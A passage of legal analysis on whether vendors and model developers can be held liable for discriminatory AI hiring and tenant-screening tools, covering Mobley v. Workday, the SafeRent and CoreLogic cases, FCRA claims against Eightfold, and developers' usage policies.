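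*Darden* helps determine who is an agent, but not whether the agent or only the employer must pay, which is the question Workday raised with *Miller*.

*Loper Bright* bears more directly on Mobley's age claim. Workday argued that the ADEA allows employees, but not job applicants, to bring disparate-impact claims. A 2017 district court decision, *Rabin v. PricewaterhouseCoopers*, had allowed applicants to bring them, but Workday said *Rabin* relied on a kind of deference that *Loper Bright* ended. Lin rejected that argument on March 6, 2026, reasoning that *Rabin* did not depend on deference.

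The employment lawyer Heather Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, treats Workday's arguments as weak and suspects that they were partly meant to cause delay. She is right that *Loper Bright* does not stop courts from agreeing with an agency. But the underlying argument about applicants is serious, because Workday had cited decisions by the full Seventh and Eleventh Circuits that rejected such claims.

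Workday asked to appeal the question to the Ninth Circuit immediately. Lin refused in July because an appeal would not "materially advance" the end of the case, according to Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026). The age claim, which more people have joined than any other part of the case, therefore faces a risk on appeal that the race and disability claims do not.

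### How much of the decision the vendor holds

A rule based on delegation must specify how much an employer has to delegate for it to apply. Chang proposes looking at "decisional weight," meaning how much of the decision the vendor's product makes in practice.

| Product | Is the vendor an agent under Chang's test? | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Software that rejects applicants before a recruiter sees them | Yes | Rejections that arrive faster than anyone could have read the application |
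| A score or ranking that a recruiter reviews | Yes, if recruiters almost never depart from it; no, if it is one input among several | How recruiters treat low-ranked applicants; marketing claims about time saved |
| A database that stores applications without scoring or filtering them | No | The product's functions |

A vendor is easiest to treat as the employer's agent when its software rejects applicants automatically, but only if the vendor's model determines who is rejected. Software that rejects applicants who lack a license the employer requires is just applying the employer's rule.

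Rankings are a harder case. Suppose 1,000 people apply, and the recruiter reads the top 50 applications and interviews ten people. Nobody considered the other 950 applicants, so for them the ranking worked much like an automatic rejection, even if the recruiter chose the ten carefully. If an employer says its recruiters often disagree with the software, that may be true only of the applications they read.

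A recruiter who follows 95% of the software's recommendations may be deferring to it, or may have read the résumés and reached the same conclusions, so even a low rate of disagreement can be misleading. A more informative test is whether the recruiter's choices change when the recommendations do. In the hiring experiment described earlier, participants' choices changed a great deal. An employer could run a similar test by hiding the scores from some of its recruiters at random.

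Chang argues that a recruiter's formal right to disagree with a biased ranking does not make the ranking harmless. In *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), the Supreme Court held that a biased supervisor's act can cause a firing even if someone else makes the final decision. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), it held that a balanced final result does not excuse a discriminatory step in the selection process. Both decisions help show that a ranking can cause a disparity for which someone is liable, but they concerned the employer's own liability, so they do not show that the company supplying the ranking is the employer's agent.

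Another weakness of the test is that Workday could be the agent of an employer whose recruiters always follow the ranking but not of one whose recruiters ignore it, though both use the same product. Workday might not know in advance which kind of customer it had. A court might also have to examine each employer's habits, which would make it difficult for applicants to sue as a group. Lin has used a broader test, which requires only that the software take part in the decision.

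Vendors may object that agency liability would severely damage the software industry. Chang replies that staffing agencies and recruiters have faced similar liability for decades, that sellers of plain tools would be exempt, and that vendors can divide the cost with customers by contract. The comparison with staffing agencies is imperfect because one model can affect applicants at thousands of employers, so a single defect could cost the vendor far more. It could also harm far more people, which is a reason to give the vendor an incentive to find the defect.

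### The age collective

On May 16, 2025, Lin allowed Mobley to invite other people to join his age claim. The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) explains that age claims use collective actions, which people must actively join. To get permission to notify potential members, Mobley only had to make substantial allegations that they were in a similar position. Workday could ask the court to break up the collective once there was more evidence.

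Four other people over forty supported the motion. Each said they had submitted hundreds of applications through Workday and received almost nothing but rejections. Workday responded that the proposed group had no members because the company does not recommend applicants. Lin pointed to a feature called Candidate Skills Match, which compares the skills in an application with those in the job posting and rates the match for the employer as "strong," "good," "fair" or "low." She wrote that someone rated "low" could count as having been denied a recommendation.

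The collective covers people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday since September 24, 2020, if three things are true:

- Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application.
- The result was not a recommendation to hire.
- Workday reported the result to the employer or rejected the person automatically.

Lin excluded people whom the software screened using only criteria the employer had chosen. For them, Workday would be no different from the spreadsheet in her earlier example.

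Workday objected that employers use its features differently and that some applicants were not qualified. Lin replied that the main question, whether the system has a disparate impact on people over forty, is the same for everyone. An applicant can seek a court order against a practice that makes them compete on unequal terms without proving they would have been hired. Qualifications could still affect who receives money.

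She also accepted that the effect might vary between employers, since plaintiffs could try to prove the net effect with statistics. This approach is risky for plaintiffs because a combined figure can hide disparities in individual positions, as it did in the pymetrics records.

The size of the collective has caused confusion. Chang writes that it brings together about 1.1 billion "processed" applications, while Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, writes that this many were "rejected" using Workday's tools. The figure comes from a line in Workday's own brief that Lin quoted: "1.1 billion applications were rejected using Workday." This does not mean that AI rejected them all, because "rejected" also covers applications that a recruiter read and then declined by clicking a button in Workday. The figure also counts applications rather than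 people, and Lin noted that it ignores the limits in her definition, so it is not the size of the collective.

In July 2025 Lin added two features from HiredScore, which Workday had acquired in 2024. Spotlight measures how well an application matches a job, and Fetch brings past applicants to recruiters' attention. According to Chang, Workday argued that HiredScore was a separate product on a separate technology platform. Lin included the features anyway and postponed the argument that HiredScore's scoring methods were materially different. Workday could exclude a customer by showing that the customer had received no scores or rankings, or had never used the AI features to score or screen anyone.

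The order addresses who should be in the collective at a preliminary stage, so Chang reads too much into it by concluding that a vendor's liability extends to a whole family of products. Fetch also complicates the earlier ruling that Workday is not an employment agency, since pointing recruiters to past applicants seems closer to finding candidates than screening does.

### The rulings of 2026

In January, Lin said evidence indicated that the plaintiffs' lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel" and questioned whether they could represent a class, according to *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Law360's running list of reports on the case. The lawyers had recently asked to add new plaintiffs and claims, including sex discrimination claims.

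In the March 6 ruling that kept the age claim, Lin dismissed two sets of claims but let the plaintiffs try again. They had brought claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act on behalf of people outside the state without explaining the connection to California. They had also not explained how screening software could detect the conditions behind the disability claim of Jill Hughes, who has asthma and has survived cancer.

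The plaintiffs suffered a more practical setback on May 29, when Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused to make Workday hand over its bias-testing data, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. She held that attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had curated it and used the results. Sellers reports that Workday publicly says it "rigorously" tests its products to confirm that they do not harm protected groups. The plaintiffs can't check this claim against the protected data, so they must do their own analysis. If Workday later relied on those tests in its defense, it would probably have to disclose them.

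On June 22, Lin let the revised California claims proceed (MLex, *US judge finds Workday must face Calif. discrimination claims*, 2026). The plaintiffs now alleged that Workday designed and ran its tools from its California headquarters and that the rejections originated there. According to HR Dive, Workday did not dispute this. On that basis, people who lived and applied for jobs outside California could sue under California law.

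The June ruling also gave the plaintiffs a second way to sue the vendor, under California law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that Workday had argued it could be liable under state law only if its customers were. Lin disagreed, citing *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks* (2023), in which the California Supreme Court held that an employer's agent can be directly liable for its own conduct. If the Ninth Circuit accepted Workday's reading of *Miller*, the federal claims could fail while the California claims survived. California has also adopted a regulation that defines agents in terms similar to Lin's.

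Hughes's disability claim also survived this time. She now alleged that software can detect signs such as medical leave or a pattern of treatment and recovery, and screen people out because of them. No court has found that Workday's tools do this. Lin dismissed a claim of discrimination against Asian Americans and struck a theory about Workday's hiring of its own staff because the plaintiffs had added both without permission.

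### Workday's attempt to end the group claims

In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify a class action, as Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) reported in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*. Workday responded on November 10 with two filings, described in *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). In one, it opposed the proposed classes, which cover race, sex, age and disability. In the other, it asked Lin to break up the age collective. Lin has not ruled on either filing.

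Workday first argues that its customers are in charge. More than 11,500 organizations use its software, and each chooses whether to switch on Candidate Skills Match, Spotlight or Fetch and how to configure them. Recruiters then decide whom to reject, so Workday says a court could judge only job by job whether it was an agent. This argument would be strong under Chang's test, which depends on how recruiters behave. It is weaker under Lin's, because an employer that switches on a scoring model doesn't write the scoring rule, and switching it on may be how the employer delegates the work.

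Workday also returns to the argument that Lin postponed in 2025. It says two different companies built the three features and trained them on different data. If so, evidence of a disparity in Candidate Skills Match would do little to show a disparity in Spotlight. The plaintiffs might answer by dividing the case by feature, which would leave them with smaller groups but a clearer practice to challenge.

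More than 15,000 people have joined the age collective, and Workday says there is no evidence that its AI ever scored the overwhelming majority of them. This is a serious problem for the plaintiffs because membership depends on having been scored. But the relevant records are on Workday's systems. At the 2025 hearing, the company acknowledged that it could see which customers had enabled AI features and, with those customers' consent, could identify an applicant's Candidate Skills Match rating. Lin may want to know whether the plaintiffs failed to ask for those records or could not get them.

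The plaintiffs' declarations may be their weakest evidence. According to Workday, the declarations describe the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and nearly 500 that had not. In 2024 Lin inferred possible discrimination because Workday was the common factor in Mobley's rejections. That inference is much less persuasive if most of the employers had the AI features turned off.

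The comparison does not rule out discrimination by the software. Suppose older applicants have a 5% chance of an interview at employers without the feature and a 3% chance at employers with it. Nearly all of them would report rejection or silence from both groups of employers, even though the feature cut their chances by two-fifths. To detect this effect, the plaintiffs need to compare selection rates for older and younger applicants rather than collect accounts of rejection.

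The plaintiffs may not be able to prove a disparate impact on older applicants. Workday says the data it produced contain no ages, and that the plaintiffs' expert therefore did not analyze age and declined to give an opinion on causation. In 2025 Lin suggested estimating applicants' ages from graduation years or work experience so that the parties could notify them. The same information might support a statistical analysis, but estimates would introduce errors, and some older applicants leave dates off their résumés. Without any comparison by age, the claim would probably fail even if Workday is an agent.

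Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. She could break up the collective without deciding whether Workday was any employer's agent. If she does, its members could still sue individually, but each would need to pay for evidence about a model that may have affected only some of their applications.

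## Suing vendors under housing, credit-reporting and aiding-and-abetting law

Mobley's federal claims depend on whether Workday was an employer's agent, but other laws use different tests. Liability under the Fair Housing Act depends on whether a company made housing unavailable, and under the Fair Credit Reporting Act on whether it sells reports about people. Many state laws also cover anyone who helps someone else discriminate. A rejected applicant may find one of these tests easier to meet, though each law has gaps.

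### Two housing cases against one company

The two leading housing cases involved the same company, CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, later renamed SafeRent Solutions. It sold landlords a criminal-record search called CrimSAFE and a numerical rating called the SafeRent Score. In July 2023, a federal judge in Connecticut ruled after a trial that the company was not liable for CrimSAFE. Six days later, a federal judge in Massachusetts let a lawsuit over the SafeRent Score proceed.

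The Fair Housing Act makes it unlawful to refuse to rent, or to "otherwise make unavailable or deny", a home because of race or another protected trait. A screening company does not rent out homes, so the plaintiffs in both cases had to show that the company had made a home unavailable.

Judge Angel Kelley's *Memorandum and Order on Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (2023) summarizes the allegations in the Massachusetts case, *Louis v. SafeRent*. Mary Louis, a Black woman, had a housing voucher that covered about 69% of her rent. Metropolitan Management Group rejected her apartment application because her SafeRent Score was too low. She offered references from landlords and employers, but Metropolitan replied that it did not accept appeals and could not override the screening result. The apartment she eventually found cost $200 a month more.

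The SafeRent Score runs from 200 to 800 and draws on credit history, bankruptcies, overdue accounts and eviction records. According to the plaintiffs, it ignored vouchers, even though a housing authority pays the voucher's share of the rent directly to the landlord. Landlords chose the minimum score but could not change the formula, and SafeRent did not tell them how much each factor counted.

The plaintiffs had no figures on whom SafeRent's customers had rejected, so they relied on national credit data. In October 2021, 45.1% of Black consumers and 18.3% of white consumers had subprime credit scores. If a landlord rejected everyone with subprime credit, 54.9% of Black consumers and 81.7% of white consumers would remain eligible, an impact ratio of about 0.67. Kelley accepted the inference that a rating based largely on credit history would also exclude more Black applicants, and declined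 to penalize the plaintiffs for not knowing SafeRent's secret formula. At trial they would have needed better evidence, because they were suing on behalf of voucher holders, all of whom have low incomes, and credit scores may differ less by race within that group than in the whole population.

SafeRent's main defense was that landlords, not SafeRent, make housing decisions. The Justice Department (2023) filed a statement opposing this defense, arguing that the work of tenant-screening companies falls "squarely within the statute's reach." Kelley also rejected the defense at that stage, reasoning that if SafeRent alone controlled how it calculated the scores, and landlords relied on them, it effectively controlled who got an apartment.

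The Connecticut case began when Carmen Arroyo asked to move into a larger apartment with her son Mikhail, who had a brain injury from an accident. The property manager, WinnResidential, rejected Mikhail because CrimSAFE had found a criminal record. The record was a pending shoplifting charge that Pennsylvania later withdrew. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's *CFHC v. CoreLogic Rental Prop. Sols* (2026) explains that the landlord chose which kinds of offense mattered and how far back to look, up to 99 years for convictions and seven for charges, and that CrimSAFE then searched for matching records.

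| | SafeRent Score | CrimSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the criteria | SafeRent chose the factors and their weights; the landlord chose the minimum score | The landlord chose the offenses and the time limits |
| What the landlord could see | The score, but not the formula | The full record by default, though WinnResidential hid it from on-site staff |
| Who made the decision | The landlord, allegedly by following the score | The landlord, which could approve someone despite a match |
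| What the judge had to go on | Allegations, which she had to accept as true | Evidence from a ten-day trial |

CrimSAFE resembles the spreadsheet in Judge Lin's example because it applied a rule that the customer had written, whereas the vendor wrote most of the rule behind the SafeRent Score. This is a good reason to treat the two products differently, but the stage of each case also mattered, as Kelley noted when she distinguished the Connecticut ruling. At a trial, SafeRent might have shown that landlords often make exceptions. The second plaintiff, Monica Douglas, got her apartment after appealing a landlord's initial rejection.

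### What the Second Circuit requires

The trial judge in Connecticut had held that the Fair Housing Act did not apply to CoreLogic. On February 20, 2026, the Second Circuit rejected that reasoning but reached the same result. It held that the Act excludes no class of defendants, so a company can be liable without being a housing provider. But the plaintiff must prove that the company proximately caused the denial. Under *Bank of America v. Miami* (2017), the harm must come at the "first step" after the company's conduct, and it is not enough that the company could foresee it.

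After CoreLogic supplied the software, WinnResidential decided which records counted and which employees could see them, and it decided to reject Mikhail. CoreLogic had also told its customers to check the records and apply their own policies.

Arroyo argued that CoreLogic could have prevented the harm by leaving old records and mere charges out of its reports. The court said that federal law lets CoreLogic report convictions of any age and charges less than seven years old. Arroyo also relied on *Staub*, an employment case about a biased supervisor. The court said that *Staub* applies when the final decision-maker is only a conduit for another person's bias, and that any discriminatory policy here came from WinnResidential.

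That last point could allow a lawsuit over a score. A vendor that picks the factors and weights has made at least part of the policy, and a landlord that cannot see them has less room for judgment. But the landlord still chooses the cutoff and decides whether to make exceptions. A court that applied the first-step rule strictly might hold that those choices break the causal chain, which would protect almost any vendor that formally leaves the decision to its customers.

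Such a strict reading would give too much weight to formal control. WinnResidential told a state commission that it did not know the facts behind the criminal-record findings because it had "trust" in CoreLogic's reports. The strict reading would also fit poorly with the insurance cases that the Second Circuit cited to show that the Act covers more than housing providers. When an insurer refuses to cover a house, the buyer typically loses the house only because a lender then refuses the mortgage.

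The decision binds federal courts in Connecticut, New York and Vermont, but not Kelley's court in Massachusetts. It also makes suing harder for fair housing groups. The court held that the Connecticut Fair Housing Center did not gain standing by spending money to investigate CoreLogic and educate the public. Kelley had allowed a community agency to sue SafeRent because low scores made it harder for the agency to find apartments for its clients. An agency that helps clients this way still has a better argument for standing than one that mainly does advocacy. The limit on standing matters because a single applicant can rarely afford to investigate a vendor's effects across many landlords.

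### The SafeRent settlement

SafeRent settled before trial for $2.275 million, according to Cohen Milstein, a law firm that represented the plaintiffs. The court approved the settlement on November 20, 2024, and the *SafeRent Final Approval Order* (2024) records no objections from class members. ABC News' *Class action lawsuit on AI-related discrimination reaches final settlement* reports that SafeRent admitted no fault. The company said it still believed its scores were lawful but called litigation "time-consuming and expensive."

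For five years, SafeRent may not give landlords scores for applicants with vouchers, or use scores to recommend accepting or declining them. According to Bloomberg Law's *SafeRent’s $2.3 Million Deal in AI Screening Tool Suit Approved* (2024), a landlord that wants a score must first certify that the applicant does not hold a publicly funded voucher.

The ban should help voucher holders, because a score that ignores the voucher poorly predicts whether the landlord will receive the rent. But it does little for other applicants. A Black applicant without a voucher may get the same score as before, since the ban does not require SafeRent to change how much credit history counts. SafeRent also depends on landlords to certify truthfully. A landlord that can no longer buy a score for a voucher holder might still reject that person over their credit history, and would then have to defend its own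 policy.

### Treating an applicant's score as a consumer report

Arroyo also sued CoreLogic under the Fair Credit Reporting Act for refusing to show her Mikhail's file. CoreLogic had asked for a power of attorney, which Mikhail could not legally give. The trial judge awarded $1,000 in statutory damages and also punitive damages. The Second Circuit reversed because Arroyo never sent a valid copy of the court certificate that gave her authority over her son's affairs, even after CoreLogic told her what was wrong with it. But the court accepted that a delay in seeing the file could cause real harm, since she could have had the shoplifting charge dismissed sooner.

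A claim under the Fair Credit Reporting Act does not require proof of a racial disparity. In January 2026 two job applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued the hiring-software vendor Eightfold AI under the act. Their *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act*, by lawyers at Outten & Golden and Towards Justice, alleges that Eightfold rates applicants from 0 to 5 on their "likelihood of success," using data from employers, the applicants and outside sources such as LinkedIn and GitHub. The plaintiffs say that employers typically look only at highly rated applicants, and that the others may never learn that Eightfold exists.

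The plaintiffs must show that the score is a consumer report and that Eightfold is a consumer reporting agency. Congress defined both terms broadly in 1970. A consumer report is any communication by such an agency that bears on matters such as someone's "character, general reputation, personal characteristics or mode of living" and that a business uses or expects to use to decide on credit, insurance or employment. A consumer reporting agency is a company that, for a fee, regularly assembles or evaluates information about people to supply such reports. The plaintiffs argue that Eightfold assembles information when it builds a profile and evaluates it when it calculates a score.

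If they are right, the employer and the vendor would both have duties. Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations* (2026) describes some of them. The process would work roughly as follows:

1. Before obtaining a score, the employer tells the applicant in writing and gets permission. It also certifies to the vendor that it will follow the law.
2. Before rejecting someone because of the score, the employer provides a copy of the report and a summary of the applicant's rights, then waits a reasonable time.
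3. If the employer still rejects the applicant, it sends a second notice.
4. If the applicant disputes a fact in the report, the vendor investigates and corrects any error, usually within 30 days.

A willful violation carries statutory damages of $100 to $1,000, according to the National Law Review. With one violation for each of 100,000 applicants, damages would total $10 million to $100 million, far more than SafeRent paid. The plaintiffs also invoke California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act, which has similar and in some respects stricter rules.

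Eightfold denies the allegations and says its platform "operates on data intentionally shared by candidates or provided by our customers." If Eightfold scored only the résumé that an applicant sent to an employer, its product would look more like software that the employer runs on its own files. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau made a similar distinction in 2024, when it issued guidance that a company could be covered if it used public data or other customers' data to generate scores. The bureau added that collecting people's data to train a scoring algorithm could be enough, which might cover most vendors with their own models. It withdrew the guidance in May 2025, so the plaintiffs can cite the reasoning but not rely on it as current policy.

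Eightfold has two other possible defenses. The Act does not cover a report that contains only a company's own transactions or experiences with the person, although this exception would not help if the score drew on outside profiles. Eightfold could also argue that any violation was not willful. In *Safeco v. Burr* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a company does not recklessly violate the Act if it follows a reasonable reading of unclear text, even if that reading is wrong. Without a willful violation, the plaintiffs would have to prove actual losses, which would be difficult for people who don't know whether they would have been hired.

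TechTarget's *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026) objects that the plaintiffs are stretching old consumer-reporting laws to settle a question legislators should settle. The law's age is not a strong objection, because Congress was already worried about computerized files in 1970 and chose a definition that includes "evaluating" information. The plaintiffs' argument seems strong if Eightfold combined applications with outside data, and much weaker if it did not.

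Even if the plaintiffs win, credit-reporting law would be a limited remedy for discrimination. Applicants could use the dispute process to correct a wrong job title, but not to challenge a model that marks them down for an accurately recorded gap in employment. The Act also lets an agency withhold "risk scores or predictors" when someone asks for their file, so an applicant might have to get the score from the employer's notice. But that notice would also name the vendor, making it much easier for applicants to find out whom to sue for discrimination.

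No court appears to have decided whether Eightfold's scores are consumer reports. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) still described the question as open on October 1. The plaintiffs filed in a California state court, and the case had moved to federal court by late April, according to Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026).

### Helping someone else discriminate

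The plaintiffs in *Louis* also sued SafeRent under Massachusetts's housing discrimination law, which lists the kinds of company it covers. Kelley did not decide whether a screening company was among them. She relied instead on a provision that makes it unlawful "to aid, abet, incite, compel or coerce" discrimination. The state's highest court had held in *DiLiddo v. Oxford Street Realty* (2007) that a company with a role in choosing tenants could be liable under that provision. Kelley let the claim proceed because SafeRent allegedly supplied decisions on rental applications.

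An aiding-and-abetting claim avoids arguments over whether a vendor is an employer, landlord or agent. But the plaintiff normally has to prove that someone else, such as a landlord, discriminated and that the vendor knowingly helped. If the landlord can justify using the vendor's score, the landlord has committed no violation and the claim against the vendor fails. A vendor that loses may owe damages, and a court may order it to change its conduct.

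States disagree about how much the helper must know. In *Lopez v. Commonwealth* (2012), a case about police promotion exams that a state agency prepared for cities, Massachusetts' highest court said the helper must share an intent to discriminate and know that it is playing a supporting role. This requirement is very hard to apply to disparate-impact claims, because a vendor can't share an intent its customer never had. Kelley did not discuss the requirement, so SafeRent could have raised it if the case had continued.

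New Jersey's test is easier to meet. Under *Tarr v. Ciasulli* (2004), the helper must be generally aware of its role in an illegal activity and must knowingly give substantial assistance. Suppose a vendor's own testing shows one customer's impact ratio is 0.6, and the vendor knows the customer has no evidence that the score predicts anything. If the vendor keeps supplying the score, it has probably met the knowledge requirement. Unfortunately, a vendor that never tested has a better defense, though courts could reduce this problem by treating deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

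State consumer protection laws can also apply to vendors, but private plaintiffs have had mixed success. Kelley dismissed the claims against SafeRent under the Massachusetts statute because the plaintiffs had not alleged egregious conduct. By contrast, EPIC's *Judge Says DC Consumer Protection Law May Hold Tenant Screening Company Liable* reports that a judge in Washington, D.C., let similar claims proceed against the screening company RentGrow and held that the Fair Credit Reporting Act did not displace them.

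### Business agents under California law

California's Fair Employment and Housing Act also covers employers' agents. In *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks* (2023), which Judge Lin cited against Workday, employers had made job offers that depended on a medical screening by an outside company. The plaintiffs alleged that the company asked every applicant intrusive questions unrelated to the job, including about mental illness, cancer and menstrual problems. Kristina Raines declined to answer one question and lost her offer. She sued both the screening company and the employer.

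The court's rule of direct liability applies to business agents that have at least five employees and, on the employer's behalf, carry out activities the Act regulates. Earlier decisions had protected individual supervisors from personal liability, but the court saw less reason to protect a business. A company that screens applicants for many employers may be best able to change a discriminatory practice, and it can factor the risk of liability into its prices.

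Unlike aiding and abetting, this theory doesn't require the plaintiff to prove that the vendor knew about the discrimination or that its customer is liable. For a disparate-impact claim, the plaintiff must still show that the screening caused an unjustified disparity.

A vendor's best defense is probably that it only sold a tool and was not the employer's agent. *Raines* left open how much control, if any, the employer must have over the conduct in question, so this argument is still available, although California's regulation on agents makes it harder. The dispute over what Workday's customers control therefore matters under California law too.

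### The complaint against Intuit and HireVue

An applicant can bring claims against both the deployer and the vendor. In March 2025 the ACLU of Colorado and other lawyers filed a discrimination complaint with the EEOC and Colorado's civil rights agency against Intuit, a software company, and HireVue, which sells video-interview software. They filed it on behalf of D.K., an Indigenous and Deaf woman who worked for Intuit in seasonal jobs and sought a promotion.

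D.K. had to complete a video interview on HireVue's platform. According to the complaint, she asked for captions written by a person, and Intuit refused. After rejecting her, Intuit allegedly sent feedback advising her to "practice active listening." Her lawyers argue that automated speech recognition works less well for Deaf speakers and speakers of some English dialects, so software that relies on it to score interviews may give them lower scores.

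Both companies denied the allegations. HireVue said Intuit had not used its AI-based assessment for the interview. If that is true, the claim that an algorithm scored D.K. unfairly would probably fail, but Intuit would still face the claim that it refused to provide captions. If the software did score her, HireVue is more likely than Intuit to know how well its speech recognition works for Deaf applicants.

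D.K.'s lawyers named both Intuit and HireVue, which made it harder for either company to blame a party absent from the case. Colorado law also forbids anyone, employer or not, to aid or abet employment discrimination, so D.K. may have a claim against HireVue even if HireVue was not Intuit's agent. The lawyers would still have to show what HireVue knew and how its product contributed to the decision.

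## When the product runs on another company's general-purpose model

A vendor can build a screening product by paying to use a large language model that another company developed, instead of training its own. Suppose a vendor builds a résumé ranker this way. For each applicant, its software sends the model the résumé, the employer's job posting and a prompt with instructions to give a score from 0 to 100. The model runs on the developer's servers and returns the score. The vendor's software then sorts the applicants by score, and a recruiter at the employer reads the top 50 résumés.

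If the ranker has an unjustified disparate impact on women, the employer is liable under the ordinary rule, and the vendor may be liable as the employer's agent. No court appears to have decided whether the model developer could be liable too.

### A developer that hosts the model

Judge Lin treated Workday as a plausible agent because employers had delegated part of hiring to it. Here the employer delegates the ranking to the vendor, and the vendor delegates the hardest part, judging each résumé, to the general-purpose model. The vendor's own code may do little more than sort numbers, like the spreadsheet in Lin's example. If a court asked only whose software took part in the decision, the model's developer would be an obvious candidate.

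The common law of agency sets a stricter test. The developer would have to act on the employer's behalf and under its control, and it may never have heard of the employer. An agent can appoint a subagent to do part of its work if the principal permits it, but the subagent must also agree to act for the principal. A developer that offers its model on the same terms for screening résumés as for suggesting recipes looks more like an ordinary supplier. A plaintiff would have a better argument if the developer had helped design the ranker or adapted a version of the model for it.

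California's rule may reach further. The regulation, as Chang quotes it, covers anyone who acts on an employer's behalf "directly or indirectly" to perform a function the employer traditionally performed. The word "indirectly" gives a plaintiff some basis for pursuing the model's developer and not just the vendor, but the plaintiff would still have to show that the developer was acting for the employer.

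Each of the three companies controls a different part of the process. The developer trains the model and decides when to replace it, the vendor writes the prompt and can switch to another model, and the employer writes the posting and decides how far down the list to read.

The table shows how the other theories apply to this developer and to one that has only published its model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) for others to run.

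| Legal test | Developer that hosts the model | Developer that only published the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Fair Housing Act: the harm comes at the first step after the company's conduct | Difficult to meet, because the vendor and the landlord both act afterward | Even more difficult |
| Fair Credit Reporting Act: the company regularly assembles or evaluates information about people, for a fee, to supply reports | Arguable, because it charges for processing résumés, but the vendor supplies the report | Very unlikely, because it never handles applicants' information |
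| Aiding and abetting: the company knowingly helps someone discriminate | Possible if it learns of a specific unlawful use and keeps providing the model | Unlikely, because it usually doesn't know who is using the model and can't take it back |

The plaintiff's best way to hold a developer that hosts the model liable is probably to show that it knew an employer was breaking the law. The developer would not learn that from a published audit showing that a model slightly favors men. It would come much closer to knowing if the vendor reported a low, unjustified impact ratio at one employer. Developers therefore have a reason not to ask vendors for their test results.

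### A developer that publishes the weights

Chang argues that a company that publishes a model's weights is not the agent of an employer that runs the model itself, because the employer has not delegated anything to the publisher by contract. The conclusion seems right, but a better reason is that the publisher does no work for the employer, receives no instructions from it and never sees a résumé. Agency can exist without a contract, and the publisher may in fact have a contract with the employer in the form of a license, though a license only permits the employer to use the model.

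The same reasoning applies when a vendor downloads the weights and builds a ranker on them. The vendor then performs the whole screening function, which makes it harder to argue that someone else's system judged the applicants. If the vendor runs the model on rented cloud servers, the cloud company is a fourth company in the chain, and it neither trained the model nor wrote the prompt.

Publishing the weights also lets the vendor retrain the model or alter its internal calculations, which it usually can't do with a model it reaches over the internet. This is a practical reason, in addition to the legal one, for a vendor that uses published weights to carry more of the responsibility. But the vendor may lack the staff to make such changes, and the publisher can't correct copies that other companies already have.

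### *Walters v. OpenAI*

Chang uses a defamation case to show the limit of developers' liability. The journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarize a real lawsuit, and the summary included a made-up embezzlement accusation against the radio host Mark Walters. Riehl realized within about 90 minutes that it was false. Walters sued OpenAI, and a Georgia trial court ruled for the company in May 2025.

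Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, notes that the court gave three independent reasons for ruling in OpenAI's favor. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, and he could not recover damages. Chang draws a different lesson, that Riehl had not delegated any decision to OpenAI because he chose the prompt and judged the answer.

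This case is a poor match for the résumé ranker. Riehl checked the one answer he received, but nobody checks the scores of applicants ranked below the top 50. The court also relied on OpenAI's warnings that ChatGPT makes mistakes. A similar warning to the vendor would not help an applicant who never sees it, and disparate-impact law does not depend on whether anyone believed the score.

The court's discussion of fault is more relevant. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent because it released ChatGPT knowing that it would sometimes invent facts. The court answered that under such a rule a developer "could not operate a large language model like ChatGPT at all," however careful it was. A developer could make the same objection to liability for every biased product built on its model. But disparate-impact law would not make a developer liable for every disparity, because it already lets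 a defendant justify a practice that causes one. The law professor Eric Goldman, in his blog post *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, thought Walters's case so weak that it offers only limited guidance on when developers are liable.

### How usage policies pass responsibility down the chain

Developers also set conditions on how customers may use their models. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, prohibit "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review." The listed areas include employment, housing, insurance, and "financial activities and credit." OpenAI adds that its rules are "no substitute for legal requirements."

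In the example, OpenAI's customer is the vendor, but only the employer can make sure that someone reviews each decision. To comply, the vendor has to require this review in its own contract with the employer, and the duty ends up with the recruiter. The policy does not define "human review," so it is unclear whether reading only the top 50 résumés is enough. Even if a recruiter looks at every score, the hiring experiment described earlier suggests that people often follow biased recommendations.

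If an applicant accused OpenAI of knowingly helping an employer discriminate, OpenAI could argue that the employer had ignored this condition. But by listing employment as a sensitive area, OpenAI shows that it expects customers to use its models there. The policy describes the penalty for breaking the rules as losing access or something similar, and it promises nothing to rejected applicants.

OpenAI's ban on classifying people by "inferring sensitive attributes" may make bias testing harder. A vendor without demographic data may need to estimate applicants' race to calculate an impact ratio, and the ban appears to stop it from using OpenAI's models for that.

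OpenAI once knew more about its customers' products. Until October 2022, companies had to wait for OpenAI to approve each application, and until that November they had to register each one. OpenAI now monitors for violations instead. Companies still need its advance approval to resell direct access to its models, but not merely to run a product on one.

### What audits of language models found

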